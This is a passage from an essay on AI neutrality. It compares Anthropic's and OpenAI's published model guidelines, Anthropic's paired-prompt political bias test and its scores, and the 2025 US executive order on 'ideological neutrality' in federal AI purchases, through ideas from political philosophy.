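They want chatbots to make disagreement visible instead. This would help someone who is still making up her mind, but it isn't neutral either. Mill would have welcomed a chatbot that kept presenting the other side, but one of Cassian's monks might ask for help keeping his vow and not want to hear the case against vows. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka recognise a version of this problem, since any test of whether a chatbot changes its mind on principle depends on somebody's view of what is principled.

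### What the developers' rules cover

Developers also write down how they want their systems to behave. Anthropic published a constitution for its chatbot, Claude, in January 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026.

Anthropic's constitution compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people across deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. It should also be able to argue for a view in words its supporters would accept. This restraint applies where reasonable people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, and Claude should still say so when the evidence is clear. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions within their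 own purview and take their projects seriously, however eccentric.

According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the Model Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and people's instructions are ordinarily the best evidence of what they value. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, emphasised intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a concern about access and opposes AI that only a few people control or benefit from.

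| Passage | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: serve people on every side of a divide | Persons |
| Anthropic: balance and restraint on contested questions | Ways of life, and rival views about justice |
| Anthropic: respect decisions within a person's own purview | Persons, but it needs a view of what is theirs to decide |
| OpenAI: wide access to AI's benefits and control | Persons |
| OpenAI: serve what people value | Ways of life |
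| OpenAI: human agency | Persons or ways of life, depending on its meaning |

Anthropic and OpenAI have different reasons for not ranking ways of life. Anthropic's is that its model should show restraint, like an official who serves the whole public. OpenAI's is closer to deference. Its model should help the user live by her values because they are hers. If the woman says that her family comes first, both approaches would have the chatbot help her on those terms. If she only asks what she should do, a chatbot following Anthropic's approach can set out both sides, but one following OpenAI's must first find out what she values.

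A chatbot that respects each person's own decisions gives everyone the same authority, but it can still take a side. The woman's relatives may think that a daughter's departure is a decision for the whole family. If the chatbot treats it as hers alone, it has sided with her, even if it never says that ambition is better than duty.

"Human agency" could have the same effect if it means that each person should direct her own life. But it could mean only that people rather than machines should make the important decisions, which a monk and an entrepreneur could both accept.

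Neither document requires the chatbot to give everyone's interests equal weight in every conversation. Claude and ChatGPT mainly help their user, and the father has no say unless his daughter mentions him. Both companies limit the harm their systems may do to others, but within those limits the assistant can be as partial to its user as a lawyer is to a client. In Barry's terms, this is partial conduct under a rule that may itself be impartial, provided that everyone has similar access to an assistant. If only the daughter has one, it may strengthen her side of a family argument.

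### A test of political even-handedness

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test, *Measuring political bias in Claude*. It gives a chatbot pairs of requests that differ only in their political side, such as requests to argue for the Democratic and the Republican approach to health care. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from essays to jokes. A separate copy of Claude compares the two replies in each pair and judges whether they are equally thorough and engaged. It also checks whether they mention opposing views and whether the chatbot refuses to help.

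Most models did well on even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% and GPT-5 89%, while Llama 4 scored 66%. These models are now more than a year old. Scores depend on the grader's standard for equal treatment. This is a particular worry when a company uses its own model to grade competitors' models, although Anthropic published the test so that others could repeat it.

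The test measures something close to Patten's neutrality of treatment, since it compares the help each side gets, regardless of which side persuades more people. It also resembles neutrality in voting theory, because it swaps the parties' names and checks whether the quality of the replies changes.

But the paired requests mostly come from the two sides of American politics. A chatbot could argue equally well for both parties' health policies and still give poor answers to a monarchist or to someone who wants religious law. Many of the disputes are also about justice, such as who should pay for health care, rather than about how to live. The test doesn't measure whether a chatbot takes a family's values seriously when a woman asks about her father.

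### The US order on "ideological neutrality"

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and meet a standard of "ideological neutrality", which requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

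The order governs what the government buys, not what companies may offer to the public. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 2026 and to put the two principles into their contracts. Under the order, companies can show that they comply by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions, specifications and test results.

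The word "intentionally" makes this mainly a standard for developers' intentions, like neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification. It isn't a standard of equal treatment, because the order gives one movement's ideas as its example of dogma and names none from the other side. Supporters of DEI would add that their ideas are about how to treat people as equals, so the order also takes a position on justice. The order's defenders can reply that the general rule covers every ideology and that DEI is only an example.

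A standard based on intentions also has the weakness that Patten found in the case of the state church. The tilt towards secular and self-expressive answers that Zhang and colleagues measured could come from the text that models learn from and the answers that raters happen to see, without any developer wanting it. A company whose chatbot never offered the woman a reason to stay with her father could then satisfy the order, as long as nobody there had meant to leave that reason out.
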